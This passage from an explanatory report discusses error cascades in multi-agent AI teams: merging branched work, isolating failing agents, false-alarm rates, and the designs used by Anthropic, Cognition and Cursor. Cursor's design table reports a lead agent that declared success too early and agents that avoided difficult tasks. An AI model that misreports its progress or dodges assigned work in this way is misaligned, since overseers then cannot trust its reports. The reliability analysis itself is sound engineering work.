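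These runs contained no planted errors, so the 19-point gain shows that giving evidence to the right agent improves ordinary answers, but not how many cascades it prevents. The method also needs healthy runs for comparison and new measurements whenever the workflow changes.

### Merging work that has branched too far

Large teams can fail because agents keep opening new lines of work without merging the results. *Do Agent Societies Develop Intellectual Elites?* (Venkatesh and Cui) found that the ratio of merges to steps that expanded the work fell from 0.21 in small teams with short cascades to 0.07 in the largest cascades among 512 agents.

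The remedy compares the two kinds of activity within each cascade. When expansion gets too far ahead, the system postpones new subtasks and objections and tells agents to combine the existing branches first. Task success rose by a relative 2% for question answering in a chain and 12% for planning in a mesh. A relative rise of 12% would take a success rate from 50% to 56%.

The timing of merges matters because merging at fixed intervals cut some useful lines of work short. But the experiment measured task success and didn't track false claims. Like a hub, a merge can carry one agent's mistake into the combined result, so it would be sensible to check that result immediately after each merge.

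### Switches that isolate an agent

An agent team can cut a failing agent's outgoing links, much as a power grid can disconnect a failing region. The simplest trigger is a message that keeps failing its checks. Xie and colleagues' layer limits how many times an agent may rewrite a blocked message. Once the agent reaches that limit, the layer removes the claims that contradict the record, labels unresolved ones as high-risk, and lets the rest through. This isolates a claim without losing the agent's other work.

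Cruder defences did much worse in the same tests, often preventing a cascade by stopping the work. AGrail, which accepts or rejects whole messages, kept the planted error out of 79% of final outputs, but only 11% of runs produced usable output. A defence that blocked suspicious hand-offs between agents kept the error out of 76% of final outputs, and 16% of runs produced usable output.

False alarms add up quickly in a team that sends many messages. Suppose a check wrongly rejects 2% of correct messages and the team sends 100 messages per run. If one rejection is enough to isolate an agent, 87% of runs without any errors will lose at least one agent. If a second, independent check with the same false-alarm rate has to agree, this falls to 4%. The second check should use different evidence or a different model, so that the two are less likely to make the same mistake.

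The rest of the team needs a way to continue while an agent is isolated. In the heat-pump team, the writer could use the last notes that passed a check and leave the sales chapter unfinished. Before the researcher rejoins, the system should also remove the false claim from the researcher's context, for example by restarting the agent from a point saved before the error. Otherwise the claim may come back. Fresh starts have a related use in Cursor's coding teams, where Lin reports that agents still need them from time to time to counter drift and tunnel vision.

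Many current systems rely on people to interrupt the agents. The Decoder cites a late-2025 study in which 68% of agents in production completed at most ten steps before a human intervened. Their intervention limits how far an error can spread, as long as they check the evidence and not just a confident summary.

### Two views from June 2025

Developers of large agent teams have mostly designed them by fixing whatever went wrong. Their accounts help identify problems, but none includes a controlled test of how coupling affects rare failures.

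Anthropic published an account of its research system on 13 June 2025. The Decoder's *Anthropic shares blueprint for Claude Research agent* describes a lead agent that plans the search and starts several subagents to look for information in parallel. Willison's (2025) blog post *Anthropic*, which quotes the company's account, explains that each subagent has its own context and condenses what it finds for the lead agent. The agents therefore form a star, with the lead agent at the center, and the messages between them are short.

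Early versions of Anthropic's multi-agent research system sometimes started 50 subagents, and agents distracted one another with updates. According to Willison, Anthropic dealt with this mainly by rewriting the prompts. The lead agent waits for its subagents to finish before it continues. *How We Built Our Multi-Agent Research System* (2025), an unofficial summary, notes that letting the agents run without this pause would save time but make it harder to stop errors from spreading.

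ByteByteGo's *How Anthropic Built a Multi-Agent Research System* reports that the system scored over 90% higher than a single agent on Anthropic's internal test, but used about 15 times as many tokens as an ordinary chat. The comparison therefore doesn't show how much of the gain came from the team's structure and how much from more computation.

In the same month, Cognition, the company behind the coding agent Devin, argued against such designs. According to jxnl.co's *Why Cognition does not use multi-agent systems* (2025), it objected that every action involves decisions that nobody writes down. Two subagents that can't see each other's work may choose different coding styles or interfaces, or write the same function twice. Giving each subagent the main agent's full history helps, but subagents working at the same time still can't see each other's latest choices, so Cognition preferred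 a single agent.

The two companies had different tasks in mind. Researchers can read different web pages without interfering with each other, and the lead agent can reconcile their findings later, but programmers who make incompatible choices produce code that doesn't fit together. Sharing the full history prevents only some of these conflicts. It also passes every earlier mistake to every subagent, so checking the history first makes sharing it safer.

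### How Cursor's coding teams changed

Cursor has published the most detailed record of trial and error. Fortune (2026) covered its experiment in January 2026, when hundreds of agents worked together on a web browser. Lin's *Towards self-driving codebases* describes the designs that came before the final one.

| Design | What went wrong | What Cursor changed |
|---|---|---|
| Equal agents share a task file | Agents waited for access to the file and avoided difficult tasks | Gave agents separate roles |
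| A planner, a lead agent, workers and a judge | The slowest worker delayed everyone, and the plan couldn't adapt | Let the lead agent plan as it went |
| One lead agent plans and manages everything | It had too many jobs, stopped at random and declared success too early | Used several planners, each responsible for one part |
| An integrator checks and merges all the work | Hundreds of workers had to wait for one agent | Removed the integrator |

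In the final design, each worker has its own copy of the code and sends only one message, a report to the planner that requested the task. The report includes any concerns and unexpected findings. Planners can start other planners for smaller parts of the project, so the messages follow a tree.

The workers are still coupled through the code, because one worker's bug can break another's program. Cursor first required every change to be fully correct before an agent could submit it. A single typo could halt the whole team, and many agents would rush to fix the same problem and get in each other's way. Lin found it better to tolerate a small error rate, which stayed roughly constant as agents fixed one another's bugs. He suggests having an agent clean up a separate final version of the code before release.

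That approach suits software because compilers and tests expose many errors with little effort. A false sales figure in a report doesn't cause an error message, so a research team that tolerated mistakes in the same way might never find them.

Cursor later had to add some coupling back. The Decoder reports that planners sometimes built the same feature twice without knowing it, or blocked each other with competing edits. In a newer system, agents record their decisions in shared design documents, and the compiler checks the code's references to those documents. A neutral agent resolves conflicting edits. Several reviewers look at different evidence, such as a worker's full history, only its output, or only the code. No reviewer caught everything, but together they were more reliable.

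Cursor compared the old and new systems by asking each to rebuild the database program SQLite from its manual. In one pair of runs, the old system had more than 70,000 conflicts between edits and the new one had fewer than 1,000. But the old system also made 68,000 changes in two hours, compared with roughly 970 for the new one. That is about one conflict per change for the old system, and the published figures don't rule out a similar rate for the new one. The finished programs are stronger evidence for the new system. Every version of it eventually passed all the tests. With one pair of models, it used 4,645 lines of code, while the old system used 19,013 and passed 97% of the tests. Cursor changed the documents, the handling of conflicts and the reviews together, so the comparison can't show which change helped most.
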